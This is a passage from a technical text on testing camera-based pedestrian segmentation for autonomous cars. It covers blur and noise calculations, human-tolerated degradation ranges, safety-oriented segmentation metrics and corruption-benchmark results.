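With a focal length (F) of 2,000 pixels, a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, an exposure of 20 milliseconds and a distance of 20 metres, the blur is 2,000 × 1.5 × 0.02 / 20 = 3 pixels. This focal length is realistic because it fits an image about 1,950 pixels wide with a horizontal view of 52°, the angle of the camera tested in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. Examples in *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* (Lin, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) fit the same formula. The paper estimates a blur of 3.9 pixels for a target moving at 10 km/h, 25 metres away, with an exposure of 15 milliseconds, which implies a focal length of about 2,360 pixels.

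At 20 metres, three pixels span 3 centimetres. An adult's body is about 50 pixels wide at that distance, so it stays easy to see, but a white cane is one or two pixels wide and can disappear into the background. A cyclist crossing at 5 m/s is blurred by 10 pixels, which is more than the width of the bicycle's tubes, about 3 pixels.

Motion blur from a pedestrian crossing the road spans 3 centimetres at any distance, so relative to the pedestrian's size it is the same near or far. But with the focus at 2 metres, defocus blurs everyone beyond 20 metres by about 4 pixels, which matters more for pedestrians who appear smaller in the image. A child 1.1 metres tall is 110 pixels tall at 20 metres and 63 at 35 metres.

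When the car turns, the whole image moves, and the blur is roughly F × turning rate × t at any distance. At 20° per second with a 20-millisecond exposure, the blur is about 14 pixels. The car can easily turn this fast at an intersection, where it also has to detect pedestrians crossing the side street.

### Low light and long exposure

Lin and colleagues explain that when a camera lengthens the exposure in low light, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the exposure time and motion blur grows in direct proportion to the exposure time. The table applies the formulas to a dark coat 20 metres away, with read noise equivalent to 5 photons. The photon counts are assumptions for illustration.

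| Light and exposure | Photons per pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio | Blur, pedestrian | Blur, cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, 1 ms | 10,000 | 100 | 0.15 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| Night, 5 ms | 25 | 3.5 | 0.75 pixels | 2.5 pixels |
| Night, 10 ms | 50 | 5.8 | 1.5 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Night, 20 ms | 100 | 8.9 | 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Night, 40 ms | 200 | 13.3 | 6 pixels | 20 pixels |

None of the night settings gives an image that is both sharp and low in noise. A daytime photograph with 3 pixels of added blur still has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, so it can't represent the night image at 20 milliseconds, which has a ratio of 8.9.

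The results of separate tests can't simply be added up either. Li and colleagues simulated an obstruction in front of the camera and distortion by the windshield, separately and then together. The combined performance loss was not the sum of the two separate losses.

The developer can't test 81 million combinations, but there are fewer to test when degradations share a cause. The exposure control uses one setting at a given light level, so the developer needs only one row of the table for each light level, not every pairing of noise with blur. The developer still has to combine independent causes. If 20% of approaches to pedestrians happen in the dark and 5% with a dirty windshield, both conditions apply in 1% of approaches. The running example allows the dangerous pattern in only 1 of 10 million approaches, so the developer can't dismiss this combination as rare.

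### Where to set the severity limit

The developer has no test results for images degraded beyond the severity limit and should assume that the segmenter misses everyone in them. In the running example, such images may then occur in at most 1 of 10 million approaches, unless the car detects the degradation and slows down. A limit that covers 99% of approaches is therefore not enough by itself.

**Benchmark levels.** A corruption benchmark is a test set made by adding artificial noise, blur, compression or weather to clean, labelled images. ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, has 19 kinds of corruption, each at five preset levels. The levels make it easy to compare networks, but a level number doesn't give a measurable quantity, such as a number of photons or pixels. The risk calculation needs the share of approaches in which the camera reaches a given level, and the level number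 alone isn't enough to work that out. The 0-to-1 scale that *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) uses for twelve camera degradations has the same limitation. To use such results in a safety case, the developer has to look up the setting behind each level and convert it to a physical quantity for the car's own camera.

**Limits from the camera and the ODD.** The developer can also calculate the noise and blur, as above, from the darkest street in the ODD, the camera's longest exposure and the fastest cyclist that should be expected. Laboratory measurements then show whether the real camera matches the calculation. The engineering association IEEE (2025) has published a standard for such measurements, IEEE 2020-2024. Image Engineering, which sells test equipment and whose engineers contributed to the standard, lists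 what the standard covers in *Test solutions for IEEE-2020 KPIs*.

- **Contrast:** how well the camera separates different contrasts, including when there is noise
- **Flicker:** how the camera copes with flickering lights, such as those in electronic road signs
- **Dynamic range:** whether it captures bright and dark parts of a scene at the same time
- **Flare:** stray light that does not come from the object in that part of the image
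- **Spatial frequency response:** how much fine detail it resolves
- **Noise:** unwanted artefacts in the camera's output
- **Geometry:** whether objects appear in the right place

IEEE describes the standard as a suite of test methods, so the developer still has to find out how much noise or flare the segmenter can tolerate. The listed attributes do not include compression. IEEE has authorised a follow-on project that includes the effects of installing the camera in a vehicle and of the system's dynamic behaviour.

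A limit on a measured quantity is useful only if that quantity predicts the segmenter's errors. In *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) simulated the optical errors of many windshields and applied them to KITTI images, which had no windshield blur because the camera was on the roof. They then compared a segmenter's mIoU with several optical measures.

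Two measures in the industry's requirements predicted the mIoU poorly. One is refractive power, the degree to which the glass acts as an extra lens. The other is the contrast that remains in a stripe pattern repeating every four pixels (the "half-Nyquist" frequency). Windshields with the same value on either measure could lead to different mIoU. The Strehl ratio, which compares the contrast across patterns of every fineness with that of a perfect lens, predicted the mIoU much better. Defocus did more damage than astigmatism, which blurs the image differently in different directions. The comparison used only 40 test images and mIoU, so it does not show which measure best predicts missed pedestrians. A developer would have to repeat it with the miss rate to find out.

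### The human-tolerated range

Hu and colleagues use human vision to set the limit. They measure how much an image can change before people become worse at recognising objects in it, and require a vision network to handle the same range of change.

Settings such as a blur radius are a poor basis for this, because the same setting can affect two images differently. Brightening helps in a dark image and hurts in one that is already bright. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visual change, Δv, between the original and the changed image. They build it from two existing formulas for image quality. One, VSNR, estimates whether people can see the change at all. The other, VIF, estimates how much of the visual information is left, with 1 meaning as much as in the original:

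- Δv = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image
- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

They then set two requirements. Under **correctness-preservation**, the network must be right at least as often on changed images within the human-tolerated range as on the originals. Under **prediction-preservation**, its answers on changed images must match its answers on the originals, right or wrong, at least as often across that whole range as they do when the changes are barely noticeable. The second requirement needs no labelled images, so a developer can check it on large amounts of ordinary driving footage.

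To find the range, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose between "car" and "not car". No participant saw two versions of the same image. The experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each of eight kinds of change, and five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers. The range ends at the Δv where people did significantly worse on the changed images than on the originals or, for the second requirement, where their answers became significantly less consistent.

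| Change | Limit for correctness | Limit for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift of red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could still recognise cars when defocus had removed nearly all the information that visual information fidelity (VIF) measures. For Gaussian noise, defocus and frost, people tolerated more severe degradation than ImageNet-C includes, so a network can do well at level 5, the benchmark's highest severity, and still fail on images that people find easy. For brightness, ImageNet-C went beyond the range that people tolerated.

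Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under Gaussian noise, but the standard deviation of that difference was 0.61 percentage points, so the noise may have done no harm. ResNet50 failed because passing requires confidence that accuracy does not fall at all, and even a network that loses no accuracy would usually fail. Some losses were larger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, JPEG compression raised one classifier's error rate from about 0.5% to 6.4%.

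A model can also do well on one requirement and badly on the other. Another classifier ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed CIFAR-10 images but last for keeping its predictions consistent. In a car, an object whose label keeps changing as compression varies could disrupt the tracker, even if average accuracy is good.

Both requirements average over mild and strong changes, so they can hide a high miss rate under strong changes. For a safety case, the developer should report the miss rate separately for each severity level.

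Applying the limits to a segmenter raises further problems. Participants only had to decide whether an image showed a car, which people can do from a rough shape, whereas a segmenter has to find the pixels of a distant child in a crowded street. Hu and colleagues also define requirements for segmentation, measured by IoU, but they did not test segmentation, and IoU can stay high when a segmenter misses a person who takes up few pixels. The limits also change with the images. For JPEG compression, the limit was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues say that the human data apply only to the task and kind of image used in the experiment.

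A developer would therefore need a new experiment with street scenes from the car's own camera, and could include children, cyclists and wheelchair users as separate groups. This is practical, since the 5,000 answers for each kind of change took only about 1,000 seconds of viewing time.

The experiment may also understate what people can do in traffic, because a driver sees a pedestrian move, rather than a still image, and has more than 200 milliseconds to look. The eight changes did not include motion blur.

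The biggest problem arises at night. If people can't recognise a pedestrian in a dark, noisy image, the image is outside the human-tolerated range, and Hu and colleagues' requirements don't apply to it. But a car whose ODD includes unlit streets will still encounter such pedestrians, and the limit of one crash per 100 million kilometres also covers crashes with people a human driver wouldn't have seen. The developer can use the human-tolerated range as a minimum, but the ODD determines how far beyond it the segmenter has to work. If it can't, the car has to drive more slowly in such light or stay off those streets.

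## Choosing metrics that reflect danger

For every degradation and severity on the list, the developer has to measure how well the segmenter still works. The mIoU can stay almost constant while the segmenter stops detecting most of the pedestrians. Several other metrics are available, but each leaves out something a safety case needs.

### What mIoU hides

The mIoU on Cityscapes is an average over 19 classes. Suppose heavy blur reduces the IoU for persons from 80% to 40% and leaves the other 18 classes unchanged. The mIoU falls by 40/19, or about 2.1 points, which looks like an ordinary difference between two networks. If the developer has also retrained the segmenter and gained 2.3 points in each of the other classes, the mIoU rises slightly.

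Reporting the IoU for persons separately solves this problem but leaves another. A person's area in the image shrinks with the square of the distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 340 by 100 pixels at 10 metres. At 40 metres it is 85 by 25 pixels, a sixteenth of the area. Suppose the test images show 10 adults at 10 metres and 20 at 40 metres. The segmenter labels the near ones perfectly and the distant ones as road. With the area of one distant adult as the unit:

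IoU = (10 × 16) / (10 × 16 + 20 × 1) = 160 / 180 ≈ 0.89

The segmenter has missed two out of three people. A metric that counts pixels also gives children less weight than adults, because a child 1.1 metres tall covers less than half the area of an adult at the same distance.

Cityscapes offers an early remedy, the instance-level intersection over union (iIoU):

iIoU = iTP / (iTP + FP + iFN)

Here iTP and iFN count the correct and missed pixels of the class, with each pixel weighted by the average size of a person in the data divided by the size of the person it belongs to. In the example the average size is 180/30 = 6 units, so every adult counts for 6, near or far. The iIoU is 60 / (60 + 120) = 0.33, which is the share of people the segmenter found. False positives stay unweighted because a pixel wrongly labelled as person has no actual person's size to set its weight.

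The iIoU still measures pixels. A segmenter that labels 60% of each person's pixels scores 0.6, and so does one that labels 60% of the people perfectly and misses the rest. The running example counts a person as detected if at least half of their pixels are labeled, so the first segmenter misses no one and the second misses 40% of people. The iIoU also gives a person in a distant park the same weight as one in the lane.

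### Dense clusters of wrong labels

Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, start from the position of the wrong pixels. A few hundred of them scattered along the outlines of buildings do no harm, but the same number in one block in front of the car could be a person. Their test has three steps:

1. Discard errors outside a critical region. In their experiment, this region was at the bottom centre of the image and took up 60% of its width and 70% of its height.
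2. Discard errors on the edge of an object if the wrong label is that of the class across the edge. The planner has to keep enough distance from obstacles to make up for such errors.
3. Move a square window of k by k pixels across the image and compute the error density, the number of remaining wrong pixels divided by k².

The image is unsafe if the density of wrong pixels reaches a threshold in any window at or above a minimum size. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, 8 wrong pixels in a 5-by-5 window make the image unsafe because their density is 0.32. Larger windows must be checked too, because errors can be sparse in every small window but dense in a bigger one. Cheng and colleagues show a pattern in which no 2-by-2 window has a density above 1/4 but a 3-by-3 window reaches 4/9.

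They tried the test on Cityscapes with a minimum window of 20 by 20 pixels and a threshold of 0.5, and present two sample images. In one, the segmenter labelled 86% of the pixels correctly, and the test result was "unsafe". In the other, it labelled 84% correctly, and the result was "safe". The test can therefore rate a less accurate segmentation as safer than a more accurate one. Nobody checked what a planner would have done with either image, so these examples don't show whether the test is right.

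The window size needs care because the area a window covers depends on the camera's focal length. Cheng and colleagues assume that an object 10 metres tall fills the image's 1,080-pixel height at 50 metres, so one pixel covers 0.93 centimetres and 20 pixels cover 19 centimetres. That implies a focal length of 5,400 pixels, which requires a strong telephoto lens. If the developer halves the resolution of the running example's images before segmentation, the focal length is 1,000 pixels. One pixel then covers 5 centimetres at 50 metres, and the 20-pixel window covers an area one metre square.

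The table shows what happens with this focal length if the segmenter labels a whole person as road. It treats people as rectangles, the adult 0.5 metres wide and the child 0.3. Step 2 removes one pixel on each side.

| Missed person | Size in pixels | Width after step 2 | Highest density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult at 50 m | 10 × 34 | 8 | 0.40 | Safe |
| Adult at 35 m | 14 × 49 | 12 | 0.60 | Unsafe |
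| Child at 35 m | 9 × 31 | 7 | 0.35 | Safe |
| Child at 20 m | 15 × 55 | 13 | 0.65 | Unsafe |

In the running example, the car has to start braking at 35 metres. The segmenter could miss a child between 35 and 25 metres, and every image would still pass. Larger windows don't help, because they contain even more background on both sides of a narrow figure. The developer should instead calculate the window size from the car's own camera and the smallest person expected. Cheng and colleagues also mention windows four times as tall as they are wide for thin objects such as pedestrians. A window of 7 by 28 pixels would fit inside the child at 35 metres and give a density of 1.

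The critical region can also leave people out. In an image 1,950 pixels wide with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the central 60% of the width reaches 2.9 metres to either side at a distance of 10 metres. A child waiting to cross at a kerb 3.5 metres to the side is outside it.

### Penalties for dangerous confusions

The cluster test gives all wrong labels the same weight, so a truck labelled as a bus can make an image unsafe. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, proposed a score called Safe-mIoU that weights them differently. Their dataset contains 5,000 labelled images from Indian roads in rain, fog, snow and low light, and arranges 30 classes in a tree with four levels. The distance d between two classes is half the number of steps between them in the tree. It is 1 for truck and bus, and 3 for sidewalk and motorcycle. For an important class c, the score is:

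safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − Σ (d(c, s) / 4) × (pixels of c labelled as s) / (TP + FP + FN)

The sum runs over all other classes s. For unimportant classes, only confusions with important ones count. Safe-mIoU is the mean over all classes and can be negative.

In the ten-pixel image from the background section, the segmenter labelled one of two person pixels as road, which gave an IoU of 0.5. If person and road are 3 apart, the safe IoU is 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the segmenter had labelled the pixel as rider, at a distance of 1, the result would be 0.375. (For person and rider, the paper has a distance of 1 in the text and 2 in a figure, so a developer who uses the score should publish the distances.)

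Shaik and colleagues applied both scores to InternImage, one of the best segmenters at the time. For the person class, IoU was 76% and safe IoU was 64% over all weather conditions, but in rain they fell to 48% and 15%. Missed and false pixels together made up 52% of the union in rain, so safe IoU could be 33 points lower than IoU only if the average distance was at least 2.5. The segmenter was therefore mostly confusing people with unrelated classes, and seldom with riders.

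Safe-mIoU can change which segmenter comes out on top. Shaik, Nagar and colleagues (2024), in *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic*, list six teams and two baseline networks:

| Entry | mIoU | Safe-mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| SixthSenseSegmentation | 68.54 | 63.52 |
| KweenCoders | 68.32 | 64.73 |
| SemSeggers | 67.58 | 62.15 |
| Baseline, colour and infrared | 67.30 | 62.26 |
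| Anidh & Krushna | 66.49 | 61.85 |
| Sanket | 64.82 | 60.22 |
| Baseline, colour only | 64.70 | 60.56 |
| xmba15 | 32.18 | 17.91 |

Ranking by the new score moved the team with the best mIoU to second place and swapped two other pairs of adjacent teams. The teams in each pair were less than 0.3 points apart in mIoU, so the new score changed only the order of near-ties. It is also still an average over classes, so a team can rank higher despite doing worse on persons. SemSeggers, in third place, had a safe IoU of 72% for persons, against 67% for SixthSenseSegmentation in second.

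For the colour-only baseline, *IDD-AW* gives a Safe-mIoU of 51% when all important classes count and 60% when only traffic participants do, while the competition report has these the other way round. KweenCoders lead on both versions, but a safety case that quotes Safe-mIoU has to state which one it uses.

Distance in the tree measures how different two classes are, which is only loosely related to danger. Person, pole and road belong to three different top-level groups, so labelling a pedestrian as a pole carries the same penalty as labelling the pedestrian as road. The distance is also the same in both directions, so missing a person and detecting one who isn't there get the same weight.

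### Counting missed people by distance

The limit derived from crashes is a share of people, so the most direct evidence comes from counting people. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal built software for this. Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, compare every labelled pedestrian with the patch of person pixels that covers them. Because a segmenter merges neighbours into one patch, they use a "fair" IoU:

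fair IoU = correct pixels of this person / (all pixels of this person + false pixels in the patch)

If one patch exactly covers two people of 100 pixels each, the ordinary IoU for each person is 100/200 = 0.5, but the fair IoU is 1.

The test then sorted the pedestrians into zones that a car travelling at up to 50 km/h could reach while braking. The zones extend 12.5 metres ahead for emergency braking, 25 metres for normal braking and 50 metres as a reserve, and each larger zone includes the smaller ones. The test used 50 synthetic street images and a segmenter with an mIoU of 83.5% on Cityscapes.

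| | All | Zone to 50 m | Zone to 25 m | Zone to 12.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 893 | 305 | 95 | 32 |
| Fair IoU of 0 | 244 (27%) | 15 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (3%) |
| Fair IoU of 50% or less | 659 (74%) | 125 (41%) | 12 (13%) | 3 (9%) |

Most of the overlooked pedestrians were too far away to matter at that moment. The threshold for counting a pedestrian as missed matters as much as the zone, since the miss rate in the largest zone is 5% under one threshold and 41% under another. A developer could make almost any segmenter pass by choosing the threshold after the test.

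Fair IoU is also too strict for counting misses. If the segmenter finds 80 of a person's 100 pixels and adds 70 false ones around them, the fair IoU is 80/170 = 0.47. The planner still gets an obstacle in the right place, only too large. It is clearer to count misses by the share of the person's pixels the segmenter finds, as in the running example, and the extra pixels as false alarms.

Brüggemann and colleagues describe their zones as placeholders, and a developer has to replace them. The zones assume braking at 7.7 and 3.9 m/s², but the car in the running example manages only 2.86 m/s² in an emergency and would need 34 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A pedestrian 30 metres ahead would fall in the lowest-priority zone, although the car could not stop in time. If the developer calculates the zones from the car's actual braking, the count gives the per-frame miss rate used in the binomial formula.

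Distance alone is not enough to determine which pedestrians are relevant. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested several rules for this on simulated traffic with accidents. A rule based on time to collision, the time until the car hits the pedestrian if neither changes speed or direction, selected only 3% of the relevant pedestrians, since people can turn or step off a kerb at any moment. A rule based on time to accident, which assumes that someone starts to evade, selected 97%, but 91% of its selections were irrelevant. The paper's own rule selects pedestrians based on where they could get to at 2.8 m/s, and adds everyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance. It selected 45% of the relevant pedestrians, and 96% of its selections were relevant.

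The reference labels in that study also come from formulas, so the percentages measure how far different rules agree. For a safety case, leaving out a relevant pedestrian is much worse than selecting an irrelevant one, because the segmenter can then miss that person without any effect on the result. Selecting an irrelevant pedestrian only makes the test a little harder to pass. The developer should therefore use a rule that includes pedestrians when in doubt, and also publish the count for all pedestrians.

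### Stopping distance and braking decisions

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, work with the stopping distance directly. The study comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and uses this formula:

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The test requires five detectors' average confidence that they see a stop sign to reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance, and not to fall below 0.75 afterwards. On a simulated rainy night, with an ambulance partly in front of the sign, the confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.6 metres, dropped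 to 0.55 at 13.6 metres and passed the threshold about a metre later.

Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance for all their scenarios, including the rainy ones. Under their formula, a car on a wet road would have needed to detect the sign at 51 metres. Tests on rainy images have to use the wet-road distance.

For a segmenter, the developer can record the distance from which it finds the pedestrian in every remaining frame. This checks the assumption, behind the pattern of 14 misses, that the tracker is already tracking the pedestrian when the car is 35 metres away. If it isn't, 13 misses at the start are enough to make the car brake too late, because it covers 14.4 metres without braking and has 20.6 metres left, about a metre less than it needs to stop in an emergency.

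*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* turns each miss into the braking it would demand. For a pedestrian who stands still, the formula becomes:

required deceleration = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

R is the distance, v the speed and t the reaction time, which the paper sets to 0.3 seconds. At 40 km/h, the required deceleration is 1.9 m/s² at 35 metres, 3.7 at 20 metres and 9.3 at 10 metres. The car in the running example can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s², a limit it reaches at 25 metres, so it can't stop in time if the miss continues past that point. The score for a miss is the highest value reached while it lasts. In tests of detectors on two collections of recordings, 65% to 93% of all errors stayed below the paper's thresholds for criticality. The score helps engineers decide which misses to examine first, but the paper states that it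 can't replace tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) evaluates detection by its effect on the planner's decision. The same detector ran on small and larger versions of the same images, and a simple controller then chose between keeping speed, slowing down and braking hard. The larger images changed the quality of the braking decision in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames. Among frames where both the detection score and the braking quality changed, one improved while the other got worse in 25% to 51% of cases, depending on which detection score was used. In one frame, the detector found a bus only in the larger image, but the software wrongly placed the bus in the car's path, so the controller chose to brake hard.

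A developer can test a segmenter in the same way by giving the planner the true labels, then the predicted ones, and comparing its commands. The result holds only for that planner, so the developer must repeat the test whenever the planner changes. A planner can also respond poorly to good perception. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes driving networks in which information about a hazard is available but hardly changes the planned path. When the car fails to brake, the command alone doesn't show whether the segmenter or the planner was at fault, so the developer still needs the count of missed people.

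### Missed people against false alarms

A segmenter that labels every pixel as person never misses anyone, and the car never moves. Less extreme versions of this are easy to produce. The developer can tell the segmenter to choose "person" even when another class scores higher. If p is the probability that a pixel belongs to a person, the choice with the lowest expected cost is "person" whenever

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

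If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for labeling a pixel as a person is a probability of 0.1. With a threshold this low, the network detects more people but also mislabels more shadows and signposts as people. The threshold is also correct only if the network's scores are accurate probabilities, which may no longer be true when the image is blurred.

A system can raise its recall, the share of real cases it catches, by braking more often, even when most of that braking is unnecessary. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured recall for braking episodes, which are unbroken runs of frames in which the car has to brake. Averaged over three datasets, a simple system using images 320 pixels wide braked in 72.6% of the required episodes, while a more refined system using full-resolution images braked in 67.4%. But only 23.9% of the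 simple system's braking was necessary, compared with 57.4% for the refined one. In simulated driving, where braking changes what happens next, the 320-pixel version also missed more of the required episodes than any of the three alternatives tested. An episode counts as caught if the car brakes at any point during it, even too late, so recall needs to be reported together with the recognition distance.

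Needless hard braking is dangerous because the vehicle behind may not stop in time. The crash budget can also limit how often this braking happens. Suppose one in 10,000 needless hard brakings causes a rear-end crash and the budget allows one such crash per 100 million kilometres. The car may then brake hard without cause at most once every 10,000 kilometres, which is 9 million frames at 40 km/h. If a single false detection of a person in the lane is enough to trigger braking, the segmenter may produce at most one every 9 million frames. If the planner brakes only after three in a row and false detections are independent, the limit is about 0.5% of frames. This delays braking by two frames, during which the car travels 2.2 metres.

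False alarms can persist just as misses do, since a poster of a person looks like a person in every frame. The developer therefore has to count needless brakings per kilometre on ordinary footage, using the same degradations and thresholds as in the tests for missed people. If the developer makes the segmenter more sensitive to pass the blur test, the old false-braking result no longer applies.

Separate limits on missed people and false alarms are easier to check than one combined score, in which fewer false alarms could offset more missed people. *EPSM* (2025) reduces this kind of offsetting in its single score for object and lane detection by giving more weight to the worse of the two results, but also states that the score can't guarantee safety.

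The table lists what each metric can support, for a stated degradation and severity.

| Metric | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | A software update did not make labelling much worse overall | Whether the segmenter finds people |
| IoU for persons | The segmenter labels most person pixels correctly | People who are small in the image |
| iIoU for persons | Small people count as much as large ones in the score | How many people the segmenter misses |
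| Cluster test of Cheng and colleagues | No dense block of errors above a stated size lies in the critical region | People narrower than the window or outside the region |
| Safe-mIoU | Confusions between unrelated classes are less common than in another segmenter | Where the errors are, and whether they are misses or false alarms |
| Missed people by zone | The per-frame miss rate is below 4.5% | Whether misses come in long runs |
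| Approaches with 14 or more misses | The segmenter meets the main requirement, if the tracker already knows the pedestrian | Pedestrians recognised late |
| Distance of lasting recognition | The car recognises the pedestrian in time to stop | Needless braking |
| Required deceleration | Engineers have examined the most dangerous misses first | How often such misses occur |
| Required braking episodes caught | The car brakes when it has to, with this planner | Whether it brakes early enough |
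| Needless hard brakings per kilometre | False alarms stay within their own crash budget | Missed people |

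## Testing the segmenter on noisy and blurred images

After choosing the degradations, severities and metrics, the developer can run the segmenter on degraded images. Real degraded images with labels are scarce, so researchers usually rely on corruption benchmarks.

### The standard test

1. Take labelled images that the network did not see in training, such as the 500 validation images of Cityscapes.
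2. Add one degradation, for example blur, at several severities.
3. Keep the labels. Noise and blur don't move anyone, so the pixels that belonged to a pedestrian still do.
4. Run the segmenter on every version and compare each score with the clean one.

Each scene has a clean and a degraded version, so any drop in the score comes from the degradation. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving* (2024), which tested 19 camera degradations, calls such data "paired". It lists several collections of real degraded images as unpaired, meaning their foggy or dark scenes have no clean version. A low score on them may partly reflect busier streets or smaller pedestrians.

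Reusing the clean image's labels also helps when testing on night scenes. In a real dark photograph, the person drawing the labels may overlook the same pedestrian as the segmenter, so the miss isn't counted as an error. If the image is darkened artificially, the label comes from the clean version, so the miss is counted even if nobody could see the pedestrian in the darkened version.

### The robustness score

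Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, condense the results into one number:

robustness score = mean mIoU on degraded images / mIoU on clean images

They average over the severities of each degradation first and then over the degradations. The trouble is the division. Here are two invented segmenters:

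| | Clean mIoU | Degraded mIoU | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenter A | 80% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Segmenter B | 60% | 36% | 0.60 |

Segmenter B is worse on clean images and worse on degraded ones, and has the better score.

Hamscher and colleagues used a special kind of training to double the score of DeepLabV3+, a widely used segmenter, from 27% to 54%, but its mIoU on clean images fell from 74.4% to 63.4%. Multiplying the score by the clean mIoU gives a degraded mIoU of about 20% before the training and 34% after, so most of the gain comes from better segmentation of degraded images. If the degraded mIoU had stayed at 20%, the loss on clean images would still have raised the score to 32%. The listed severities also include unaltered images (contrast at 100%, noise at zero), so a network that got nothing right on any altered image would still score roughly 7%.

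Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, use a different summary. They sum a network's error (1 − mIoU) over all severities and divide by the same sum for a reference network. With A as the reference, B gets 0.64/0.60 = 1.07, so it correctly ranks as worse. Their second version subtracts the clean errors first, which gives B 0.24/0.40 = 0.60 and makes it look far more robust than A. A safety case should report the clean result and the degraded result at each severity, and should not use ratios in its claims.

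### Results from 2019 to 2026

Kamann and Rother applied 19 degradations to Cityscapes and two other datasets, almost 400,000 images in all, and tested networks trained only on clean images. Most were versions of DeepLabV3+ with different backbones. A backbone extracts features from the image, and the rest of the network turns those features into labels. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes for two of these versions and for GSCNN, the best network on clean images.

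| Degradation | DeepLabV3+, large backbone | DeepLabV3+, small backbone | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 72.0% | 80.9% |
| Motion blur | 64.1% | 53.5% | 58.9% |
| Defocus blur | 60.9% | 49.0% | 58.4% |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4% | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Shot noise | 19.4% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| Brightness-dependent noise | 50.2% | 26.9% | 29.7% |

Noise did much more damage than blur, even though the noise figures exclude the two highest of the five severities. GSCNN did slightly better than the large DeepLabV3+ on clean images, but its mIoU under Gaussian noise was about a third of DeepLabV3+'s.

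Choosing a network by its score on clean images can mean choosing one that performs worse on noisy images. Kamann and Rother replaced one module of DeepLabV3+ with an alternative that an automatic search had found by maximising performance on clean images. The mIoU on clean images rose from 78.6% to 78.8%, but the mIoU under Gaussian noise fell from 14.9% to 7.3%.

Newer results on the same kind of test are not much better. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight segmenters with a mid-sized backbone. The segmenters scored between 76.5% and 79.3% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images and between 33% and 41% on degraded ones. Mask2Former, which uses a newer architecture than DeepLabV3+, did best on both.

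Large pretrained networks can handle degraded images well, but they don't always beat ordinary backbones on clean ones. DINOv2, which developers can use as a backbone, learned general visual features from 142 million images. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), a small version of it coped well with blur and compression. *U-SEG* (2026) tried DINOv2 because it had also done very well in BRAVO, a challenge for robust segmentation. On clean Cityscapes images, it did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 backbone, despite longer training and several other attempts to improve it. *U-SEG* attributes this to the lack of variety in Cityscapes, since a small DINOv2 easily beat ResNet-50 on a more diverse dataset.

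*Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) tested segmenters built on vision-language models under 15 types of image degradation. None was much more robust than the others, and their scores on clean images roughly predicted their scores on degraded ones. According to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), researchers have paid less attention to how ordinary degradation affects such large models than to how deliberate attacks do. So a developer can't cite the size of the pretraining data as evidence of robustness, and has to test the finished segmenter.

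Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the test has the same name. "Cityscapes-C" means Cityscapes with the corruptions of ImageNet-C, but papers choose different subsets:

- Yang and colleagues report 36% for DeepLabV3+.
- Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-MTL*, average over only four corruptions and report 58% to 61% for networks that also estimate depth.
- *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests at severity 3 only.

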